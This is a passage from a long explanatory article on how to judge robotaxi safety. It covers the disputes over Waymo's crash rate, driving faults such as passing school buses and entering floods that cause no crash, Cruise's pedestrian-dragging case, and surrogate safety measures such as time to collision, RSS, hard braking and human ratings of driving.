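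Scanlon and colleagues, who all work for Waymo, later identified a flaw in a 2024 paper by Cummings. They say she compared the number of human crashes with the number of crashed robotaxis, which makes human drivers look about 1.8 times as safe as they are. They have an obvious interest in the dispute, but anyone can check the arithmetic against the national totals.

Correcting this mistake would reverse a finding that robotaxis crash 1.5 times as often as people, but not a finding that they crash three times as often. Comparing a robotaxi count that includes every light contact with a benchmark of police-reported crashes can add a much larger error. For driverless Waymos, IIHS's full count is almost six times the number of possibly reportable crashes. Together, the two errors could make Waymo's cars look about ten times as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as they are.

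Cummings has the weaker case on Waymo's crash rate, because IIHS, which doesn't work for Waymo, found a large reduction with a method that avoids both errors. But Cruise also ran self-driving taxis at the time of the quarrel, and Chen and Shladover found that its driverless cars crashed more often than human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, while Waymo's crashed less often. Cummings's warning about coding errors also doesn't depend on the past crash rate, since a new release can introduce an error that no earlier version had.

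The argument has continued in the press, where Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) says that we don't know and The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* disagrees. They are partly answering different questions, because the first headline is about autonomous vehicles in general and the second is only about Waymo's. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* supports the narrower claim with a review of the 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026. It concluded that Waymo probably couldn't have prevented most of them.

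### What companies don't have to report

IIHS found 41 driverless Cruise crashes that a person might have reported to the police, most of them in San Francisco in 2023. Without Cruise's mileage, IIHS couldn't calculate a crash rate or tell whether 41 was high.

The 2025 change to the Standing General Order brought its damage threshold closer to the one for human drivers, so future researchers should have far fewer trivial incidents to read. But it doesn't solve the larger problem, which is that people report a smaller share of their crashes than companies do. It also means that report counts from before and after June 2025 aren't directly comparable, because a company could file fewer reports without having had fewer crashes. NHTSA dropped the zip code from the form at the same time and restored it in September 2025, so researchers who want to match crashes to neighbourhoods have a gap of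 several months.

Teoh and colleagues think reading reports by hand can't continue as fleets grow. Nearly all the descriptions were at least partly blacked out, and a few completely. They want NHTSA to mark one main record for each crash, use the same injury scale as the police, and note whether software, a person in the car or a remote operator was driving just before impact. Above all, they want every company to report its miles by month and place, and to list driverless and supervised miles separately. David Harkey, who heads IIHS, says the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion."

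Waymo supports stricter reporting, which would require little extra work from it because it already publishes its mileage. Its researchers have urged other developers to publish theirs, whether or not the government requires it. The industry's trade association has proposed a national database as part of a wider federal policy, but the legislation has stalled in Congress, according to Axios.

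## Bad driving that causes no crash

Crash rates would leave out bad driving that causes no crash even if every company published its mileage. The federal crash reports are the only national archive for tracking the safety of self-driving cars, according to Axios. A company doesn't have to file one when its car passes a stopped school bus or holds up an ambulance. Outsiders learn about such driving mostly from bus cameras, recall documents and passengers. The counts are incomplete, but Waymo has recalled its whole driverless fleet over some of these faults, in one case with no reported collisions.

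### School buses in Austin

Texas drivers must stop and stay stopped for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. Waymo's cars often stopped but then drove on too early.

The cause was partly a feature meant to keep the cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus, and would illegally drive past to clear the road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account of the fault, dates the first known case to 22 September.

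Waymo says its engineers found the cause in October, while looking into a rise in such events. By then a video from Atlanta had made the problem public. It showed a Waymo driving around a stopped bus as children got off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. The Atlanta case also prompted Austin's school district to check the footage from its own buses. The district's assistant police chief told FOX 7 Austin that bus drivers hadn't reported any Waymos (*Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*). But the cameras had recorded them, and by 20 November the district had counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year (Austin ISD, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066*, 2025).

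Waymo sent a software fix to its cars between 5 and 17 November. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children travelled to and from school, but Waymo refused. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, in School Transportation News, quotes the district's transport director as saying, "The unfortunate part is, after that, they had another two or three violations."

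Waymo filed a formal recall of 3,067 cars on 10 December, although all of them already had the fix. The district recorded more passes on 11, 13 and 19 December and on 12 January, bringing its total to 24. Another pass followed on 25 March. Children were visible in seven of the first 22 videos, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows*.

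In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether Waymo's software fix had worked. It said most of the school bus incidents it knew about had happened after 17 November 2025, when every car was supposed to have the new software. NHTSA is keeping the total confidential (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026). Waymo says it has improved and has received no citations since March, though schools were closed for part of that time.

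The later passes may not all have had the same cause. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault behind its recall, fewer than the 19 passes Austin had counted by then. The 12 January case certainly involved something else, as the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) explains in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). (The NTSB investigates accidents and recommends changes but doesn't regulate carmakers.) An empty Waymo stopped for the bus and sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

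In the same case, the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Four human drivers passed the bus while the Waymo waited, and a fifth followed the Waymo when it moved.

None of these passes caused a collision, so none of them affected Waymo's crash rate.

### Floodwater and closed freeways

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed down and kept going. The flood swept it into a creek.

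Waymo recalled all 3,791 of its driverless cars. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the recall covers software going back to March 2022, so the fault may have existed for four years before a flood exposed it. Waymo had no complete fix at the time, so it temporarily kept cars away from places and weather in which they were more likely to encounter a flooded high-speed road.

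That depended on knowing where floods would happen. On 20 May, a storm flooded streets in Atlanta before forecasters issued a flash flood advisory. One empty Waymo had to be recovered, and water briefly held up "a handful" of others.

Waymo suspended its Atlanta service, and Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that the company also suspended service in several Texas cities.

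Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, was in another Waymo during the storm. AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) reports that her car first got stuck in a flooded church parking lot. About 15 minutes later, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed. Under a bridge, other cars were getting through in the left lane, but the Waymo took the right lane, where the water was deeper, and got stuck again. Remote staff had to reverse it out twice. Her 20-minute trip took two and a half hours, and she finished it in a car with a human driver.

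A car stuck in water usually hasn't hit anything, so it doesn't add to the crash count. Officials might count the car in the creek as a crash, but nobody was in it, so it couldn't have raised the injury rate.

Waymo has had a similar problem with roadworks. In June 2026 it recalled thousands of cars after several drove past ramp-closure signs and into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways because its cars had again entered active construction zones, and the company stopped using freeways nationwide. It then filed another recall while still working on a fix. A regulator that looked only at crashes would have had no reason to act because, according to Waymo, the closed-lane incidents had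 caused no collisions or injuries (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026).

### Emergency crews and the power cut

San Francisco's fire department logged dozens of incidents in 2023 in which driverless cars obstructed its crews, for instance by stopping in front of fire engines or driving into emergency scenes. In August, according to the department, two stopped Cruise cars delayed an ambulance carrying a patient who later died. Cruise denied that its cars had blocked the way. Either way, a crash count would not include the delay. A few days later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and Cruise agreed to the DMV's request to halve its fleet.

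Driverless cars have also had trouble with police officers directing traffic by hand. In November 2026 Waymo recalled its cars because they might not stay stopped for an officer's hand signals. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, gives the number as 4,488, the entire driverless fleet. The recall followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer until something blocked its view of him. That collision was reportable, but any earlier times a car moved off too soon and hit nothing were not.

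On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Hundreds of Waymos stopped and caused gridlock, according to School Transportation News' *Autonomous Vehicle Implications*. Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it's safe to go. So many cars sent requests at once that the answers came late, and the cars waited in the road. The company suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day. It also said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dead signals successfully during the power cut.

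Stopping at a traffic light that has lost power is cautious, and one car that waits too long does little harm. The problem was that hundreds of cars did this at once, when fire engines and ambulances were likely to need the same streets. Stationary cars seldom injure anyone, so the fleet's crash rate for that night could even look good.

### The pedestrian under the Cruise car

A crash count can include an event but leave out the worst part of it. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise braked hard but also hit her. It stopped, then pulled over towards the kerb with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. The software had misclassified the impact as a side collision, which it handled by moving the car out of traffic.

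In the crash data, this incident counts as one vehicle in one injury crash, and it would have counted the same if the car had stayed where it was after the first impact. But while that impact might have been hard for anyone to avoid, almost any human driver would have known not to move the car with a person under it.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and the company recalled all 950 of its cars. Cruise's early reports to NHTSA had also left out the dragging, so the description of the crash was misleading even though the crash count stayed correct. Cruise later paid the regulator a $1.5 million penalty, as well as a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report. Autonomous Vehicle International still lists the company's handling of the case among the failures that have not led to a national safety policy.

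### Harm to riders

A car can also endanger or alarm its passengers without hitting anything. SlashGear's *Are Waymo Robotaxis Putting School Children At Risk?* mentions a Waymo that drove its passenger through a police standoff with a suspect in Los Angeles, and another that circled at the Phoenix airport with a man inside. The passenger in Los Angeles might have been shot. The man in Phoenix was probably in little danger, but he couldn't get out or make the car stop, which would be alarming in a human-driven taxi too.

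Nobody publishes a rate for such events, and they may be very rare. Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week, so even a fault in one trip in a million would produce a new story every couple of weeks.

### How much these cases matter

The main weakness of all this evidence is the lack of a human comparison. Austin's figures for school buses come closest to providing one. The district has issued more than 7,000 violations to drivers who passed its buses, and Waymo received 24 of them, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. That is about one in 290. Waymo's cars therefore did worse than average if they accounted for less than one in 290 of the miles driven around those buses. They probably did, since Waymo had only a few hundred cars in a city of about a million people, but nobody has published the mileage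 needed to confirm this.

The district's assistant police chief instead compared Waymo with individual drivers. About 98% of drivers ticketed in the first semester didn't receive a second ticket, whereas Waymo received 24 in all. This is a little unfair to Waymo, because its fleet drives far more than one person does and meets far more buses. But the complaint about learning is fair, because a person who gets a ticket usually takes more care, while Waymo's cars kept passing buses after the company had changed their software.

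Waymo may have a better comparison of its cars with human drivers than anyone else does. Before deciding on the recall, its safety board reviewed how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, but the recall report doesn't give the figures.

The danger from any one illegal pass is small. Surveys of bus drivers by state school-transport directors suggest around 40 million illegal passes a year in the United States. These passes usually kill a handful of people a year. If they killed four, that would be about one death for every 10 million passes, and two dozen passes would have roughly a 1 in 400,000 chance of killing somebody. Waymo also said its cars could still detect pedestrians as they drove past. By comparison, its cars have had about 840 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

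People who want faster adoption therefore think such stories distract from a large benefit. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes a surgeon who compares Waymo's record to a medical trial that doctors end early because the treatment works too well to withhold. By this argument, keeping robotaxis out of a city because of how they drive around school buses would injure more people than it protected.

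However, the calculation assumes that a Waymo's illegal pass is about as dangerous as a human driver's, and some of the Austin passes look worse. In one, the car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing the street, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. A child who steps out from in front of a bus may be as hard to see as the one a Waymo hit in Santa Monica. Floods are even more dangerous. The Waymo that went into the creek was empty, but a passenger could have died. Ten months earlier, in June 2025, floods in San Antonio killed 13 people, most of them in cars that the water had swept away.

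A software fault also spreads differently from a human one. The 7,000 violations in Austin came from thousands of people making separate decisions, and a new driver in another city doesn't inherit them. Waymo's August release put the same fault into about 3,000 cars in every city where they drove. A fleet a hundred times larger would have made roughly a hundred times as many illegal passes before the engineers found the cause. Shared software also means that one good fix should repair every car, but a first fix can fail, as it did in both the school-bus and freeway recalls.

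I don't think these cases cast much doubt on Waymo's lower injury rate.

Incidents of bad driving that cause no crash show faults that a regulator can ask a company to correct without taking its cars off the road altogether. These incidents may still turn the public against the cars. In *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman expects people to judge each crash by whether they would have avoided it themselves. They may judge a car that fails to stop for a school bus the same way, since nearly everyone believes they would stop.

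### Tickets for a car with no driver

Traffic tickets are the usual penalty for bad driving that causes no crash, but in many places the law assumes there is a driver to receive them. When police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn in September 2025, they had nobody to ticket. The Los Angeles Times article *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars after some failed to avoid* (2026) said that driverless cars had "gotten away with it".

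California changed this with a 2024 law, Assembly Bill 1777, which took effect in July 2026. An officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company responsible for the car, which must forward it to the DMV. The notice carries no fine, but the DMV can restrict where the company's cars drive or suspend its permit, and the freeway ban shows how much such limits can hurt a company.

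School bus citations are simpler in Texas, where the Austin district mails them to the vehicle's registered owner, which for a robotaxi is Waymo. At $300 each, 24 citations come to $7,200, too little to influence a company of Waymo's size. The recall and the federal investigations probably influenced the company much more.

Notices could eventually give California a public record of how often each company's cars break the law. But the number of notices will depend on how often an officer is there to see a violation. In Austin, even the bus drivers hadn't reported the Waymos that their buses' cameras recorded breaking the law.

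## Whether driving behaviour predicts crashes

Police officers and bus cameras see very little of how a robotaxi drives, but the car can record every gap it leaves and every time it brakes. If those records predicted crashes, regulators could judge new software after a few weeks of driving instead of waiting for it to hurt people.

The idea that driving behaviour predicts crashes is much older than self-driving cars. In the 1980s the US Federal Highway Administration published guidelines for observers who watched traffic and counted conflicts by hand, as Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026) recount in *From Lagging to Leading*. Conflicts are far more common than crashes, and engineers expected places with many conflicts to have many crashes too. There is reasonable evidence that this is true of roads, but much less that it's true of self-driving software.

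### Measuring a close call

*Ozone* (2026), a paper about a software platform for transport research, lists time to collision and post-encroachment time among the most widely used measures. Time to collision is how long two road users would take to hit each other if neither changed speed or direction:

time to collision = gap ÷ closing speed

A car that is 20 metres behind a van and gaining on it at 5 metres per second has a time to collision of 4 seconds. Researchers choose a cut-off, say 2 seconds, and count anything below it as a conflict. Time to collision misses tailgating when both vehicles are travelling at the same speed, because the closing speed is then zero.

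Post-encroachment time suits paths that cross. It is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there:

post-encroachment time = time the second arrives − time the first leaves

If a pedestrian steps clear of a car's path 10.0 seconds into a recording and the car reaches that spot at 11.2 seconds, the post-encroachment time is 1.2 seconds. Calculating it requires no guess about what might have happened. But when a driver notices the pedestrian late and brakes in a panic, the braking delays the car and lengthens the post-encroachment time, which can make a frightening encounter look safe.

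A hard-braking rate is simpler. Engineers choose a deceleration that counts as hard, then divide the number of times a car exceeds it by the distance driven:

hard-braking rate = hard-braking events ÷ miles driven

Six events in 2,000 miles make 3 per 1,000 miles.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) starts from physics instead. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who worked at the driving-technology company Mobileye, set it out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Its rule for following another car is to stay far enough back to stop in time if that car suddenly brakes. The minimum distance is:

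d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² ÷ 2b − v₂² ÷ 2B

- v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the rear car and the front car.
- ρ is the time the rear car takes to respond.
- a is the most the rear car might accelerate before it responds.
- b is the least braking the rear car will then apply.
- B is the hardest the front car might brake.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

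Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph). The rear car responds in 0.5 seconds and might accelerate at 2 metres per second squared in that time. It then brakes at 4, while the front car might brake at 8:

10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres

That is about a two-second gap. Unlike time to collision, RSS would flag a car following at half this distance, even if both cars were travelling at the same speed.

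The minimum gap depends heavily on the assumptions. If the rear car can be relied on to brake at 6 rather than 4, the minimum falls to 22 metres. If the front car might stop instantly, the minimum rises to about 65 metres, and traffic would barely flow. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors therefore want regulators to set the assumed values. They also point out that software usually responds faster than a person, so a gap too short for a human driver may be long enough for a self-driving car.

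They prove that a car which keeps this distance, and brakes as the rule requires whenever it loses it, will never run into the car in front. The proof holds only if its assumptions are true. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) shows that the formula can also miss a collision when the rear car has better brakes, because it compares where the two cars stop and doesn't check whether they collide before then.

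Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second. The rear car takes a second to respond and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared, while the front car brakes at 5. The formula gives a minimum gap of 5 metres, but the rear car gains 6.7 metres on the front car before their speeds match, so they would collide. The original proof excludes this case by assuming that the front car brakes harder, but that assumption can fail on real roads. Koopman and colleagues add a term to cover it.

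They also point out that nobody knows the braking values exactly. Wet or worn brakes weaken a car's braking, and the owner of the car in front may have fitted better tyres. A distance that is safe on an icy hill would be far longer than necessary on a dry, flat road.

Even with the right values, the proof can't show how often a car that follows too closely ends up in a crash, which has to be estimated from data.

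### Where drivers brake hard

Some of these data come from naturalistic driving studies, in which researchers fit ordinary people's cars with cameras and sensors. Researchers have used near-crashes from these studies to assess the risks of distraction, fatigue and teenage driving. Li and colleagues cite two tests, proposed by Guo and others, for whether near-crashes can stand in for crashes. The two should have similar causes, and their frequencies should be strongly correlated. Most researchers check only the correlation, because establishing causes takes detailed crash investigations.

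Li and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, ran an unusually large test of whether hard braking correlates with crashes. They compared braking records from cars connected to Google's Android Auto with about 1.7 million police-reported crashes over ten years on about 166,000 stretches of road in California and Virginia.

On California's local roads, drivers braked hard about 30,000 times and had about 7.5 reported crashes per million miles, or roughly one crash for every 4,000 hard-braking events. So one month of braking data covered 18 times as many stretches of road as the crash records did.

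Stretches with more hard braking also had more crashes, after the researchers adjusted for the type of road, the number of lanes, ramps and bends. The relationship was statistically significant in both states, and Li and colleagues call it strong. Their own coefficients suggest otherwise, at least for California. If the model uses natural logarithms, twice as much hard braking went with about 17% more crashes per mile in Virginia:

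2^0.23 = 1.17

In California the coefficient was 0.02 rather than 0.23, which makes the increase only about 1.4%. With 100,000 stretches of road in the California data, even a tiny relationship can pass a significance test. A ramp was associated with about 3.5 times the crash rate, so knowing where the ramps are would help predict crashes far more than knowing where people brake. But ramps also make people brake, so adjusting for them may understate how well braking predicts crashes by itself.

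A smaller study, cited in *Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* (2026), compared hard braking with 4.5 years of rear-end crashes at eight intersections with traffic lights. It found a strong correlation, especially for braking more than 400 feet before the stop line, but eight intersections is a very small sample. The causes of the braking and the crashes match better here than in the Google study, because a driver who brakes late for a queue comes close to a rear-end crash.

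Both studies are about places rather than drivers. A busy merge with a lot of hard braking is probably dangerous, but the driver who brakes hard there may be the one who prevents a crash. The results support using braking data to find dangerous roads, but they don't show that a self-driving car that brakes hard more often than another will crash more often.

### From near misses to a crash rate

Researchers use extreme value theory to estimate the expected number of crashes, which a correlation doesn't give. This branch of statistics estimates how often something very rare will happen from less extreme events of the same kind. *NsBM-GAT* (2025) describes two versions. One uses the most dangerous moment in each block of time, and the other uses every event beyond a set threshold.

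*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) uses the threshold version. Researchers collect conflicts with a short time to collision and fit a curve to them. They extend the curve to a time to collision of zero, which means a crash, and scale the result up to a year.

Suppose cameras at a junction record 50 conflicts under 2 seconds in 100 hours. A crash is then a conflict 2 seconds worse than the cut-off. With the usual curve, a generalized Pareto distribution, the share of conflicts that bad is:

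share = (1 + 2ξ ÷ σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ describes how widely the conflicts are spread and ξ how quickly the worst ones become rarer. If σ is 0.4 and ξ is −0.10, the share of conflicts that end in a crash is 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. The junction has about 4,380 conflicts a year, so the estimate is 4.3 crashes a year.

If ξ is −0.15 instead, the estimate drops to 0.4 crashes a year, and at −0.20 it is zero. With only 50 conflicts, the standard error of ξ is about 0.13, so the data couldn't distinguish between these values. The method needs many near misses to give a useful estimate. It also assumes that the curve keeps the same shape all the way to a crash, where there are few or no data to check it.

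*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* cites earlier research in which extreme value methods predicted crash frequency more accurately than ordinary regression did. According to *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), Anis and colleagues applied these methods to sensor data from automated vehicles in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles to estimate how crash risk changed on six networks of main roads. A later study added near misses with roadside objects. These studies show that a fleet's sensors can supply the data to estimate crash risk on a road, but to test the driving software, researchers would have to compare a fleet's near misses with its later crashes.

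### What changes when software drives

That comparison would be hard even for Waymo. Suppose one version of its software brakes hard twice as often as another, and that this raises injury crashes by 17%, as in the Virginia road data. At Waymo's current injury rate, each version would need to drive about 420 million miles for a difference of that size to be statistically significant. That is far more than all of Waymo's versions have driven together. The rarity of crashes makes behaviour measures attractive, but it also makes it difficult to check that they work.

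Researchers could instead count every reported crash, however minor. At the rate in the IIHS data, that would cut the distance needed to about 38 million miles per version. They would then have to show that minor crashes predict serious ones.

Evidence from human drivers may not apply to automated cars. Ben Simpson, a safety researcher at TRL, notes that people who break traffic rules have significantly more collisions, and he expects something similar for automated cars, particularly when they ignore right of way. This seems plausible, but a person who runs red lights may also be drunk, tired or generally reckless, whereas software can have one serious fault and otherwise drive very well. Waymo's cars, for example, passed stopped school buses but had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

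Some faults also cause near misses that the car doesn't record. If the software doesn't detect a pedestrian, the car won't brake hard and may pass a metre away without recording a close call. Reed, Balcombe and colleagues (2021) raise this problem in *A review of CAV safety benchmarking*, a report for the British standards body BSI. A car that doesn't detect a red light won't record running it. Some of the people they interviewed suggested using observers in the car or at the roadside.

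Reed and colleagues propose a technique called digital commentary driving. Advanced human drivers sometimes describe the road aloud during training so that an instructor can tell what they have noticed. A self-driving car would produce a continuous record of what it perceives, what it decides and how it responds. An examiner with a separate view of the road could then check whether the record had missed anything, such as a pedestrian. The proposal was at an early stage, and Reed and colleagues recommended trials to see whether developers could produce such data in a common format.

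Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors are more doubtful about near misses. They think any link between "almost an accident" and an accident is unlikely to hold in the difficult, rare cases. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian seems to be such a case. A record of its following distances would hardly have shown that its software might mistake having a person under the car for a side collision.

### Faulty software that never crashed

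Even if behaviour measures can't forecast a crash rate, they may still show that software has got worse. *Quality Metrics and Oracles for Autonomous Vehicles Testing* (Jahangirova, Stocco and Tonella, 2020) describes an experiment that tested this, run by researchers at the Università della Svizzera italiana in Switzerland in a project called Precrime.

Researchers took 126 measures of driving quality from studies of human drivers, such as speed, steering angle and distance from the centre of the lane. In a simulator, they could calculate 26 of these for a self-driving car alone on a track. They then asked 63 people to rate short videos of the car's driving. All but one of the 26 measures correlated with the ratings on at least one track. The car's average distance from the centre of the lane had the strongest correlation overall, at −0.64, so people tended to give lower ratings when the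 car strayed further.

The researchers then deliberately made 50 faulty versions of each of two driving programs, DAVE-2 and Chauffeur, by altering the neural network or the way it was trained. They removed every version that crashed or crossed a line, which left 28 versions of DAVE-2 and 33 of Chauffeur that would all have scored perfectly on a crash count.

For each measure, the researchers used DAVE-2 to set a limit that good driving should rarely exceed. They applied the same limits to Chauffeur and counted a faulty version as caught if it exceeded any limit on at least one section of the track.

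| Measures used | Faulty versions caught | False alarms on good driving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 33 (3%) | None |
| 2 | 33 of 33 (100%) | 7% of sections |
| 7 | 24 of 33 (73%) | None |

Together, the variation in braking and the car's greatest distance from the centre of the lane caught every faulty version. That is impressive for such a simple check, particularly as the researchers set the limits on a different program. But this result comes from the best of many settings they tried, and some other settings gave false alarms on up to 43% of the sections that the undamaged program drove.

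The simulator had no other traffic or pedestrians, so the test covered only lane keeping. It also can't show whether the faulty versions would have crashed eventually, because the researchers left out those that did crash. But it supports using behaviour measures as a warning during development, when an engineer can investigate each alarm before the software reaches a public road.

### Why disengagements failed

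In the early years, the behaviour measure best known to the public was the disengagement, in which a test driver took over from the software or the software handed control back. Companies could count disengagements from the first day of testing, and fewer per mile sounded safer. Simpson says people relied on them too much because little else was available.

The main problem with counting disengagements is that the count depends on where a company tests. A car that needs help once every 10,000 miles on quiet motorways may be worse than one that needs help every 1,000 miles in a crowded city centre. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors pointed out in 2017 that a car tested on easy roads could have no disengagements and still be unsafe in heavy traffic.

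A count of takeovers also leaves out the reason for each one. A cautious test driver may take over long before there is any danger, so a company with careful drivers looks worse than one whose drivers wait until the last second. Waymo handles this better by simulating what would have happened without the takeover. Once a company removes the test driver, nobody can take over, so the measure doesn't cover the driverless cars that people now ride in.

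All six experts Reed and colleagues interviewed considered disengagements, miles driven and collisions insufficient. Simpson would still record disengagements, along with other incomplete trips, because each one is worth investigating.

Standards bodies have tried to develop better measures. *Consensus Safety Measurement Methodologies for Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicles* (Greer, Griffor and Wollman, 2019) reports on a US government workshop where more than 110 people discussed common ways to measure safety. RSS was one of the candidates, and Mobileye and its parent company Intel were among the workshop's partners. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, recommended a set of measures in *AVSC Best Practice for Metrics and Methods for Assessing Safety Performance* (SAE International, 2021). The set combines safety outcomes with measures meant to predict them,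 and is intended mainly to help the makers of Level 4 and 5 fleets decide whether to put their cars on the road.

Companies are easier to compare when they agree on a measure, but that measure may still predict crashes poorly. Simpson calls the problem a catch-22 because researchers need data from self-driving cars to find out which data to collect.

### Who runs into whom

Crashes also provide evidence of how a car was driving beforehand. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares crash types using 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024. Some happened during test drives with a human supervisor, and up to 576 involved driverless cars.

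Two types of crash made up a clearly smaller share of the driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. The share that involved turning across another vehicle's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share, depending on which crashes counted as serious enough for a police report. The share that involved no other road user, such as hitting a pole, was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share.

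The software may wait for safer gaps before turning and monitor the road steadily, but without mileage the comparison can't rule out that the cars turn across traffic less often. A language model sorted the crashes by type from the companies' descriptions, and its mistakes probably make the result for single-vehicle crashes look weaker than it is. The result for turning would disappear only if the model had missed more than half of the turning crashes.

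In an earlier study, Abdel-Aty and Ding matched 2,100 crashes of automated and driver-assisted vehicles with 35,113 crashes of human-driven ones and found that crashes while turning were almost twice as likely for the automated group. This seems to contradict the previous result, but the two don't necessarily conflict, because the earlier study included cars that a person was supervising and counted every kind of turn.

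The largest difference was in rear-end crashes. An ordinary rear-end crash has one vehicle that strikes and one that is struck, so for human drivers as a whole the ratio of striking to being struck is 1. In crashes that involved an injury, a deployed airbag or a tow, the driverless cars' ratio was 0.121 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23), which means other drivers ran into them about eight times for each time they ran into another vehicle.

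The ratio would be low if self-driving cars hardly ever hit anyone and other drivers hit them at the normal rate. It could be just as low if, as a popular explanation has it, the cars brake so cautiously that they surprise the drivers behind them. IIHS's figures for Waymo fit the first explanation better, because other drivers ran into its cars somewhat less often per mile than they ran into human-driven cars, though that difference could be chance.

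Abrupt braking could still account for part of the ratio. If it doubled the number of times other drivers hit the self-driving cars, then without it the cars would have been hit about four times for each time they hit somebody, and the ratio would be about 0.24. The self-driving cars would still be much less likely than human drivers to run into the car ahead.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* looks for signs of abrupt braking by comparing how often the struck car was stationary. In rear-end crashes, 52% of the struck driverless cars were stationary, compared with 65% of the human-driven ones, and the paper takes this as no sign of a problem. But a car that brakes abruptly can be hit while it is still moving or just after it stops, so these figures can't show whether abrupt braking is a problem. To find out, researchers would need to know how hard each car braked in the last few seconds before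 the crash, what it was braking for, and how closely the other driver was following.

In other kinds of crash, driverless cars were stationary much more often than human-driven ones. When two vehicles collided while crossing straight through an intersection, for instance, the driverless car was stationary 20% of the time, compared with 0.4% for human-driven cars. Some of these driverless cars may have stopped in time for a driver running a red light, and others may have frozen halfway across.

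## Whether people agree on what good driving is

Almost anyone would say that a car drives badly if it freezes halfway across an intersection, but people are less likely to agree about a car that waits five seconds longer than necessary before setting off. A score for the quality of driving would have to cover both kinds of behaviour, so its usefulness depends partly on how much of driving people judge the same way.

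### What 65 drivers thought of 1,682 pairs

In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) measured how much people agree on what good driving is. Most of the researchers worked at Motional, a self-driving car company. They simulated 92 traffic situations and had a car drive through each one in several ways. They then showed people videos of two drives through the same situation and asked which was more reasonable.

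The 65 participants came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. All had driven more than 20,000 miles in North America and had passed a test on pairs that were easy to judge. They compared 1,682 pairs and made 40,560 choices, about 24 for each pair.

The researchers calculated agreement on each pair as:

agreement = difference between the votes for the two drives ÷ total votes

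If 10 of 14 people choose the same drive, the agreement is (10 − 4) ÷ 14, or 0.43. An even split scores 0 and a unanimous choice scores 1. The table gives the results as the share of people who chose the more popular drive.

| Share who chose the more popular drive | Pairs | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 180 | 11% |
| 60–70% | 146 | 9% |
| 70–80% | 325 | 19% |
| 80–90% | 268 | 16% |
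| 90–100% | 763 | 45% |

More than nine in ten people made the same choice on nearly half the pairs, but the majority was 70% or less on about a fifth of them. The median participant agreed with the crowd's overall verdict 84.1% of the time.

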